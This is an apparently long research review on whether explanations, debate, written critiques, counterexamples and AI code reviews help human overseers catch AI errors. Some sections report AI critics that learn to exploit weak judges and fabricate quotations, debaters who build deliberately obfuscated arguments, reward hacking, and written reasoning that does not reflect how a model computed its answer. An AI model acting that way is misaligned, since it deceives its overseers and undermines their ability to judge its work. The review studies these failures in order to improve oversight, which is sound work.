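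Fok and Weld describe two ways an explanation can mislead a reviewer. An AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review, which hides the mistake. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead the person to reject it. Even a person who doesn't reject it still has to solve the problem from scratch. Some answers can't be verified at all at the time of the decision. For example, two loan applicants with identical records may behave differently, and no explanation can show in advance which of them will repay.

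To support the rule, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answers, and people with the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In five, the explanations did let people verify the answers, and people with the AI outperformed both. In the other three, people with the AI also outperformed both, but they had done so without explanations too.

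The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The tasks also differed in many other ways. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because they varied how hard the explanation was to check while keeping the task the same.

Even a good explanation may let an overseer verify one answer but not its opposite. A route through a maze that reaches an exit proves that the exit is reachable, but a route that hits a wall does not prove that every other route does too. Similarly, it is usually easier to prove that a program has a fault, as with the leap-year function, than to prove that it is correct. An overseer given an argument that code is correct may have to do most of the work of reviewing the code to know whether to believe the argument, unless it comes with a proof that a computer can check. This is a good theoretical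 reason to expect counterexamples to help overseers more than explanations of why code is correct.

### Professionals who were looking for mistakes

People in these experiments might miss mistakes because they trust the AI too much or don't try very hard. Virk and Liu (2025) tried to rule this out in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. They recruited ten marketing and sales professionals who regularly used marketing data but had no professional experience in programming or data science. The language model Llama 3.1 wrote and ran code to answer eight questions about 27 weeks of sales at a fictional television company.

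Participants read a plain-English account of the code's methods and results but never saw the code itself. Virk and Liu had checked the account against the code and corrected it where necessary. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words and list its shortcomings. The three best reviewers received a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8.

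Every analysis contained at least one flaw, but no flaw was one that participants consistently noticed. All ten missed some flaws that could have led to bad business decisions. These are four examples:

| Task | Flaw | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | The AI tested only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | The AI ignored seasonal effects | Fewer than half |
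| Find out how to maximise sales | The AI never considered going beyond past levels of advertising and other factors | None |
| Add variables that help predict sales | The AI left out useful variables | None |

A lack of technical knowledge doesn't explain all of these failures. Marketing professionals know that holidays affect sales, and anyone can see that $1,000 is not the whole range from $800 to $1,200. Participants more often noticed something wrong in the account than something missing from it. Some praised the general approach without examining the steps, and one wrongly said that the AI should have used more data for testing than for training.

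For a second survey, Virk and Liu recruited 18 more professionals and split the AI's accounts into separate steps. Each participant saw four accounts with only the steps and four that also listed two alternatives for each step. Eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price when they saw the steps alone, compared with four of nine when they also saw the alternatives.

This was the only flaw the new format made much easier to find. The alternatives seemed to help on four other tasks, where people who saw them found more flaws than people who saw only the steps. These flaws were not directly related to the alternatives, so Virk and Liu suggest the alternatives may have encouraged people to think more critically. On three tasks, including the one about prices, people who saw the alternatives found fewer flaws. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical.

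The groups are so small that the gap between eight and four people could be due to chance. The AI also wrote new answers for the second survey, so comparing the two surveys does not isolate the effect of the format. Since every analysis was flawed, neither survey could measure a false-alarm rate.

Several participants wanted graphs or concrete results. A chief marketing officer objected that "we're just supposed to trust the results". If the AI's model predicted higher sales at $900 than at $1,000, showing the two predictions together would probably have exposed the pricing flaw. A missing variable might be harder to show this way. Virk and Liu tested neither idea.

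Practice at finding an AI's faults may not be enough to teach people when to rely on it. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to identify fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI that highlighted the words behind its answer. Some first practised finding faults in the AI's advice and highlights, with feedback after each of eight reviews. They then relied on the AI less, but did not get better at judging when to rely on it. The AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the later ones, so the practice may have made people too suspicious.

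### Summaries of what an AI did

Virk and Liu showed people accounts that mostly described what the code did, without arguing that it was right, so their results are evidence about summaries as much as about explanations. Kaufman and Murali similarly found that programmers judged assertions no better when an exact English comment described what each one checked.

There is much less evidence about summaries of long records, such as everything an AI agent did during a task. Even an accurate summary of a model's written reasoning could mislead an overseer about how the model reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point to evidence that the reasoning a model writes out does not faithfully represent how it computed its answer.

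### What the newest reviews add

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of people classifying things with or without an AI's help. Adding an explanation to the AI's advice improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the advice alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person given an explanation would score higher than one given only the advice between 52% and 53% of the time.

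Even this may be too optimistic, because Haag found an improvement of 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with the highest risk of bias but only 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in those with the lowest. Haag also measured overall accuracy, which combines catching wrong advice with accepting right advice. The used-car experiment shows that overall accuracy can improve without any sign that people have become better at catching mistakes.

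In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 earlier studies, looking at whether people had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. They compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When people saw explanations but never found out whether their decisions were right, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they saw explanations and got feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the margin of error includes zero.

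This matters for human oversight because overseers may not find out for months, or ever, whether they were right to approve something. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none of them randomly assigned who got it. Feedback also isn't enough. Bansal and colleagues told people after every case whether they had been right, and explanations still did not help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence.

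Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report a more favourable result in *AutoAnalysis*, which used AI agents to find 420 papers on people working with generative AI and combine their results. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, and the improvement was larger when the AI explained itself. But people could get the same improvement by deferring to an AI that was better than they were. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with an AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the finding about explanations as exploratory, since studies with and without explanations may differ in other ways.

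The averages also cover very different situations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed the review-classification data from Bansal and colleagues and an experiment on detecting deceptive text. In the deception task, where people judged poorly without explanations, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. Explanations can help more when people can't already see the relevant information themselves.

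Explanations from modern language models can still be persuasive when they are wrong. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* relays a news report that people reviewing innovation proposals with an AI's help deferred to its wrong decisions more often when it gave reasons. DHInsights reports a more encouraging result for physicians. Explanations did not significantly improve their diagnoses beyond the AI's prediction alone, but the physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. That could be useful if it led them to seek a second opinion when they were likely to be wrong. Both are press accounts of other people's research, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments described above.

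### Concrete explanations that are not counterexamples

Perhaps concrete explanations work better than abstract ones. Haag compared three kinds:

| Explanation | What it shows | Improvement over AI advice alone (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Which parts of the input mattered most | 0.11 |
| Example-based | Similar cases and their results | 0.07 |
| Counterfactual | A small change to the input that would have changed the AI's answer | −0.02 |

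Only the first improvement is statistically significant, but the three don't differ significantly from one another. The other two had too few studies to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Haag suggests that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type. For instance, hypothetical changes may help someone explore how a system works but distract someone who has to classify cases quickly.

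These results do not show that counterexamples are ineffective, because an example or a counterfactual usually does a different job. Take the function that returns true for every year divisible by 4. All three of these statements about it are accurate:

- **Similar cases:** The function treats 1900 like 1896 and 1904, which were both leap years.
- **Counterfactual:** If the year had been 1901 instead of 1900, the function would have returned false.
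- **Counterexample:** The function returns true for 1900, but it should return false.

The similar cases make the mistake look reasonable, and the counterfactual only describes how the function behaves. Neither compares the function's answer for 1900 with the right one. Similarly, a bank's AI might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £5,000 higher. The applicant learns what would need to change, but an overseer can't tell from this whether the rejection was a mistake. If the bank's rules require the higher income, the counterfactual even supports the decision.

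A counterfactual can expose a mistake when it changes something that should not affect the decision. Suppose the AI rejected an application that it would have approved under a different surname, and the bank's rules don't allow surnames to affect the decision. At least one of the two answers must be wrong, even if the overseer doesn't know which.

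## Does debate or written criticism work better when it points to something the judge can check?

Debate and written criticism probably work better when they point to something the judge can check, but the evidence is indirect. In one experiment, people did better when they saw quotations they could look up in a story, but the accompanying arguments added no benefit. AI judges benefited from a critic's objections only when the judges checked them. None of these experiments directly tested the question by giving people the same criticism in both checkable and uncheckable forms.

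### Debate, consultancy and critique

An explanation usually comes from one side, while debate adds an opponent who defends a different answer and has a reason to find fault. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one advocate. In most of these experiments the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy this way to imitate a worst case in which an AI has learned to sound right rather than be right.

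In open consultancy, a single AI argues for whichever answer it prefers, so a judge who always agrees is as accurate as the AI. Real AI systems are often right much more than half the time, which can make this method hard to beat. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with another oversight method than with open consultancy by a modern frontier model. Judges might therefore do better with debate than with ordinary consultancy, but still do worse than if they had accepted a good AI's own answer.

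A critic has a narrower job than a debater, because a critic doesn't have to defend a rival answer.

### How a dispute is supposed to narrow

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to oversee AI. The case for it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. An opponent can keep challenging the false part of an argument until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to check.

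Suppose an AI claims that 1,024 invoices add up to £500,000, when the true total is £499,000. The judge has time to look at only one invoice. The opponent disputes the total, so the AI has to give a subtotal for each half of the pile. The judge can see whether the two subtotals add up to £500,000. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent points to it. The AI then has to split that half in two, and so on. After ten rounds a single invoice remains, and the judge compares the AI's figure for it with the amount on the invoice.

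The judge never adds up all the invoices and doesn't have to trust either side. If the opponent disputes a correct total, an honest AI can lead the judge to an invoice that is also correct, and the opponent loses. Each round halves the number of invoices in dispute, so n invoices take log₂ n rounds, and a million would take 20.

This only works if the opponent can tell which half is wrong. Suppose instead that an AI argues for a conclusion in 100 steps, and each step has a 99% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The argument probably contains an error, but an opponent who challenges one step will be wrong 99 times out of 100. Halving the argument doesn't help, because each half has a 61% chance of containing no errors.

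Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it contains a flaw that nobody can pinpoint, and a dishonest debater might build one on purpose. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a form of debate to handle such arguments, in which the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to name a false one. Their work is theoretical, and none of the experiments described here tests it.

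When an argument concludes that a program is correct, a counterexample can refute that conclusion even if no one has found the flawed step, because a single failing input shows that the program is incorrect.

### Quotations the judge can trust

The early experiments with human judges used questions about science fiction stories. The judges had little or no time to read the story, so they depended on people who had.

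*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 194 online workers as judges. They had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and chose between a right and a wrong answer to each question. Professional writers had picked one to three quotations in support of each answer and written a short argument around them. The writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. Besides the story, some judges saw the quotations and arguments, some saw only the quotations, and some saw neither.

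Accuracy depended partly on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. It had either fooled earlier readers who were in a hurry, or struck careful readers as the best decoy, or both:

| What judges saw | Fooled hurried readers | Best decoy for careful readers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story only | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Story and quotations | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

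Quotations raised accuracy on all three kinds of question, and adding arguments never raised it further. Workers who said in a follow-up survey that they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who had not, but there was no such difference for reading the arguments. Nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to distrust the arguments.

This is the best evidence that checkable material helps more than argument does. But clicking on a quotation also took the judge to the right place in the story, which saves a lot of searching when the judge has only 90 seconds. The quotations may have helped because they made the relevant passage easier to find, not because they proved anything.

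Quotations can also persuade people of the wrong answer. When judges saw arguments along with the quotations, each extra quotation made them about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported.

A genuine quotation may also fit a false reading of the story. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about what an alien ship mainly wants. The wrong answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending this answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. That remark supports the word "unharmed", but the story never mentions bounty hunters.

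The two-turn experiment added counter-arguments, in case the problem was that the advocates had not answered each other. The judges were 16 freelancers who had done well in a pilot, and they had up to five minutes for each judgement. They still did no better with arguments:

| What judges saw | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

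The differences are not statistically significant. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, the share of wrong answers was almost the same with and without arguments. Both groups saw quotations, so this experiment tests only what arguments add to quotations.

### Why the opponent still matters

Debate did better when the judges could not see the story. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 student debaters and 6 members of the research team. The debaters had read the story and could show the judge short passages from it, which the software highlighted to show that they were exact quotes. The judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

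Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter and used 61% as much quoted text.

Consultants could also show certified quotations, so certification can't explain the 10-point gap between debate and consultancy. A certified quotation proves that the words are in the story, but a consultant can leave out the passage that would change the judge's mind. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the mistakes in consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can show the judge the missing passage.

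This depends on the opponent finding something the judge can check. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of them, the judge had ended the debate too early for anyone to answer the judge's final line of reasoning. The comparison with consultancy is also slightly imperfect, because the researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began. When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, debate and consultancy performed the same.

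Later AI debaters did better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again hid the stories from the judges and marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments. Much of that gain must come from learning what was in the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text.

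Verified quotations help judges who lack the source or have no time to read it. They seem to help most when an opponent can add what the other side left out. It is unknown whether the verification itself matters, because none of these experiments showed judges the same quotations unverified.

### Debates with nothing to look up

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) found that debate can help people even without certified evidence. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Another group questioned a single AI consultant instead of reading a debate. All participants were told not to consult outside sources.

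| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence beforehand | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence afterwards | 68% | 73% |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the final score is not clearly different from chance. If 92 people guessed at random, their score would be at least that far from 50% about one time in six. The debate group also happened to start 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. The gap between the two groups' final scores is only about 1.2 times its standard error.

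The consultant changed a larger share of people's minds than debate did, but moved them away from the truth about as often as towards it. After a debate, nearly five times as many people moved towards the truth as away from it.

The participants could check each argument only against the other arguments and what they already knew. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and gave up. The debater on the true side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, so there had been nothing to ban. Anyone who remembers Concorde can settle that dispute. Debate may have helped because it produced specific claims like the one about Concorde, but Carro and colleagues did not compare specific arguments with vague ones.

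The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the others changed little. Several of these models could already answer many of the questions without the debates, so they had less room to improve than people did.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, this time on claims about COVID-19, with 448 sessions of each kind. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose about twice as much after consultancy as after debate, so hearing from a single advocate can apparently make people more confident without making them more accurate.

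### Checking the wrong things

If checkable claims are what a judge needs, people with time and internet access should catch an AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues tested this on 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then had about 20 minutes to research the answer online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

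Half of them also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. For example, for a question about how to translate "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", GPT-4 suggested finding the exact meaning of the two Lojban verbs that distinguished the possible answers. Debate is meant to reach small, checkable points like this one.

The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, people without it 74%, and GPT-4 itself 75%. Ten other people who did their own research without seeing any AI answer scored 73%. The list may have been too poor for this to be a fair test, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

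More worryingly, people grew more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms any part of an answer may trust the rest more.

This could happen even to an unbiased person. Suppose a wrong answer rests on ten claims, nine of them true. Someone who looks up three of the claims at random has a 70% chance of finding all three correct, which gives a misleading impression of the answer even though each check is sound. A critic is useful if it can direct the person to the false claim.

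An earlier experiment by the same researchers hints that opposing arguments can help with this. They had 192 people answer similar questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly. But when the AI's own answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more often right (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

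In 72 conversations, people got the right answer although GPT-3.5 had originally got it wrong. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 had changed its answer. In 40, people had caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. People can spot a contradiction without knowing any law or medicine, but they would not have this chance with an AI that was wrong but consistent, or with a skilful liar.

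### Critics that say where the mistake is

In early research on written critiques, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries of texts (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

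In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an LLM critic to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

That last result suggests that people can filter a critic's claims. How easily they can do so should depend on what the critic gives them. Take the function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, and imagine a true and an invented criticism of it in each of three forms:

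| Form | True criticism | Invented criticism | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | It gets some years wrong. | It is unreliable in some time zones. | A review of the whole function |
| Located | The divisibility test needs an exception for most century years. | The percent sign should be a division sign. | Knowledge of the calendar and of Python |
| Executable | It returns true for 1900 and should return false. | It returns false for 2000 and should return true. | A way to run it, and the right answer for that year |

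Someone who can't read Python has no quick way to reject the invented complaint about the percent sign, but anyone can disprove the invented complaint about 2000 by running the function, which returns true.

Elasky and colleagues studied what happens when a judge does or doesn't check a critic's claims. Their judges were language models, so the results are only a rough guide to how people would judge. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The critic could offer an input on which the program failed, or point to a puzzle grid that didn't fit the proposed rule.

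Adding the critic improved judgements in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than after consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. One critique worked as well as a longer debate.

The judges that benefited usually worked through the problem themselves. Elasky and colleagues found signs of this in 91–100% of those judges' correct verdicts when a critic was present. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did so in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but only 16–31% with one. That judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

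This fits the idea that a criticism has to be checked to be useful, but doesn't prove it. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so checking its claims more carefully might not have helped. Five pairs are too few to separate the two explanations.

### Pointing out mistakes and establishing the truth

Experiments that train AI critics show why judges need to check what critics point to. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a language model learned to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In the main experiments, the critic's reward increased with how often the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the solution was right.

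The researchers also tried two rewards based on whether solutions were actually correct. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. It improved only slowly when the reward was for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, so being able to tell right solutions from wrong ones was evidently not enough to persuade this judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely, or that its verdicts were too noisy, for the critic to learn from them.

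They think a critic can learn to point out mistakes, or to exploit the judge's blind spots, much more easily than it can learn to convince the judge of the truth. The same reward encourages both honest criticism and exploitation. The trained critic sometimes objected to steps that the solution really had skipped, and sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time.

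The critic behaved worst when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. The judge had the solution, so a text search would have exposed the fakes. Certified quotations, like those Michael and colleagues used, would have prevented this. Kenton and colleagues report that another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, also found that trained critics learned to win with spurious objections.

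Criticism that locates an error therefore seems to help, but only if the judge can check that location and does so. Otherwise, a specific accusation may only make an invented flaw more convincing.

### Tests the judge can run

Executable tests have the strongest argument in their favour but the least direct evidence. No experiment described here gave human judges a critic's test to run. Elasky and colleagues came closest by letting critics name a failing input, but their judges were models, and they did not compare such objections with other kinds.

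When a critic offers a test, the judge can run the program and see at once whether the critic invented the result. Quotations and claims that a particular line of code is wrong are harder to check, because people may dispute what a genuine quotation means, and a judge may need expertise to see the error in the code.

The judge still needs a way to determine the right answer, and argument may help. Elasky and colleagues also ran debates on a public set of programming tasks and used the transcripts to look for mismatches between the official tests and the written instructions. A critic who explains why a result is wrong can give the judge a reason to doubt the expected answer as well as the program.

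Many tasks that people want AI to do, such as writing a business plan or a legal argument, have no executable test. For these tasks, a quotation or a contradiction may be the most checkable thing a critic can offer.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments changed only how easily the judge could check an argument. Parrish et al. came closest when they added quotations and then arguments, but the quotations also gave people new information and showed them where to read. Carro et al., Michael et al. and Khan et al. either changed the number of advocates or compared giving the judge arguments with giving none.

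A clean experiment would keep the wording the same and change only whether the judge could check it. For quotations, researchers could show judges recorded debates about a story they can't read, and mark which quotations are genuine for only half of the judges. Some of the quotations would have to be fake for the marking to be informative.

An experiment with code could show all the judges the same criticism, such as "For 1900 the function returns true and should return false", but let only half of them run the function. Some of the criticisms would have to be made up, for both correct and faulty programs.

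Researchers could repeat this with general criticisms and with criticisms that point to a specific place in the code, to learn which form is most useful. Letting the judge run the code might mostly lower the false-alarm rate, because a judge who believes every critic already rejects the faulty programs that critics complain about.

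## Does being shown one flaw make reviewers miss others?

Being shown one flaw can make people miss others in medical images. People miss more tumours when software has marked the wrong spot, and finding one abnormality makes them more likely to miss a second. The evidence for code is weaker. Developers who saw a comment about one bug found a different kind of bug slightly less often than those who saw no comment, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

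If an overseer only has to accept or reject a program, missing other flaws does no harm, because one genuine counterexample is enough to reject it. But if somebody repairs the program and the overseer has to judge it again, any flaw that nobody noticed the first time is still there.

### Looking, stopping and repairing

Suppose a program that converts numbers has one bug in its hexadecimal (base 16) code and another in its Roman numeral code. A reviewer is told that it converts 255 to 377 instead of FF. Because of anchoring, the reviewer might study the hexadecimal code, barely look at the rest, and miss the other bug. They might also stop searching because they already know of one bug. And they might repair too little, by adding a line that returns FF for 255 without fixing the conversion for other numbers.

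| Effect | What an experiment needs to detect it |
|---|---|
| Looking mainly where the known flaw is | A second flaw elsewhere that nobody points out, a group shown nothing, and a record of where people look or comment |
| Stopping after the first find | The same second flaw and comparison group, and a record of how long people keep searching |
| Repairing only the case shown | Hidden inputs that fail for the same reason, and a group that learned of the mistake in another way |

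If reviewers miss a second flaw after seeing a counterexample, the counterexample may have distracted them, or the flaw may simply be hard to find. Researchers need a comparison group that sees no counterexample to tell which. In the query experiment with concrete and generalised counterexamples, everyone saw a counterexample, so the results don't show whether it drew attention away from the query's other error.

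### One comment about one bug

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review one of two short changes to a Java program. Each change contained three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. Half of the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, about one of the two matching bugs. The others saw no comment.

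One kind of bug made the program crash when it received "null", Java's marker for a missing value. The other made it return a wrong answer in an unusual case.

| Comment shown | Bug still to find | Found by those who saw the comment | Found by those who saw none |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a null bug | Another null bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| About a null bug | Wrong answer | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
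| About a wrong answer | Another wrong answer | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| About a wrong answer | Null bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the first row's difference is statistically significant. Developers seldom check for that null bug because they assume the caller already has, and the comment reminded them to look. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments work as reminders and do not distract people from other bugs. They see no reason to hide earlier comments from later reviewers, as scientific journals often do.

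The evidence that comments act as a reminder is good, although the groups are small, but the evidence that they do no harm is much weaker. In both changes, developers who saw a comment found the other kind of bug less often. Overall, 63% found it, compared with 71% of those who saw no comment. With so few people, the true effect could be anything from a loss of nearly 30 percentage points to a gain of about 10.

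A fall from 82% to 67%, if it is real, would matter to anyone who relied on the review, though Spadini and colleagues argue that the effect would be trivial even if a larger experiment found it statistically significant. Some developers who missed the second wrong-answer bug also said they had concentrated on the first, though people may not know why they missed something.

The researchers also checked whether developers who found one bug were less likely to find another, and saw no significant effect. This is only a weak test of whether reviewers stop looking after the first bug, because careful reviewers tend to find more bugs of every kind, which could hide such a tendency.

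### A whole review written by an AI

An AI reviewer usually lists several problems rather than one. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists with 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience. They completed 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted flaws. The developers started a third of the reviews from scratch, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a review that listed every planted flaw. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but presented it as the work of an AI.

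| | No review to start from | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws in the starting review | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted flaws in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems of any kind in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Problems kept from the starting review | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time (minutes) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

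Developers added problems of their own to the AI's list. Excluding the problems they kept from the starting review, they listed about 4.7 when they started with GPT-4's review and 5.6 when they started with the complete review, compared with 7.7 when they started with no review. Some of this drop is harmless, because the starting review already listed problems they would have found themselves.

Developers who started from the same AI review tended to comment on the same lines, so as a group they covered fewer different lines, even though each final review covered about as much code as one written without AI help. In one program, three developers working without help raised eight problems between them in places that neither of the other two mentioned, compared with only three for the three developers who started from GPT-4's review. A team that adds a second reviewer to catch what the first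 one missed would therefore gain less if both began with the same AI review.

It is harder to tell whether GPT-4's review made individual developers miss flaws. Tufano and colleagues think it did, because the final reviews contained hardly any more planted flaws than GPT-4 had already found. If developers had searched as thoroughly as usual and their finds had been independent of GPT-4's, the final reviews would have contained about 71% of the planted flaws (1 − 0.50 × 0.58) instead of 50%.

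But GPT-4 may have found mostly the flaws that people also find easily. In that case the total would stay close to 50% even if nobody was distracted. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare how often developers with and without GPT-4's review found the flaws it missed. Tufano and colleagues analysed all the planted flaws together. Their estimate is also imprecise enough to be compatible with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a flaw.

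GPT-4 missed the hexadecimal bug in the example above, a planted flaw where the code used base 8 instead of base 16. Two outside developers rated the planted flaws as more serious on average than the additional problems GPT-4 raised (2.2 against 1.6 out of 3). However, between 64% and 78% of the planted flaws were problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, which, unlike the hexadecimal bug, no failing input could reveal.

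Starting from a review did not save time either, although the differences were not statistically significant. Even a complete and correct list takes time to read and check. Developers' confidence in their final reviews was about the same in all three conditions.

GPT-4 is far weaker than the AI reviewers available in late 2026, and a better reviewer would leave fewer flaws unmarked. Those flaws might be harder to find, though, and people might trust the reviewer more. Newer controlled evidence is scarce. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still relies on this experiment for its warning about trusting AI reviews too much. It also cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes, in which developers acted on many of an AI's comments but took longer on average to finish with each change.

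Reviewers' attention can shift even when nobody points to a flaw. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and others in which 106 people reviewed changes to several files. They were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first.

### Marked scans and second tumours

Researchers have studied anchoring and early stopping for much longer in medicine. Some radiologists read breast scans with software that marks suspicious areas. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which correct marks helped people find tumours. People missed many more tumours when the software marked the wrong place or left a scan with a tumour unmarked.

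Kunar then tested whether it matters when the marks appear. The participants were students with no medical training, who learned what a tumour looks like and then judged 1,000 scans in each condition:

| | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a tumour | 60 in the right place, 20 in the wrong place | 20 |
| Scans without a tumour | 225 | 675 |

One scan in 10 had a tumour, compared with only about one in 35 of the scans the software left unmarked. It is therefore reasonable to search an unmarked scan less carefully, but the tumours the software misses are the ones a human is needed to find. The same would be true of code that a generally good AI reviewer had not commented on.

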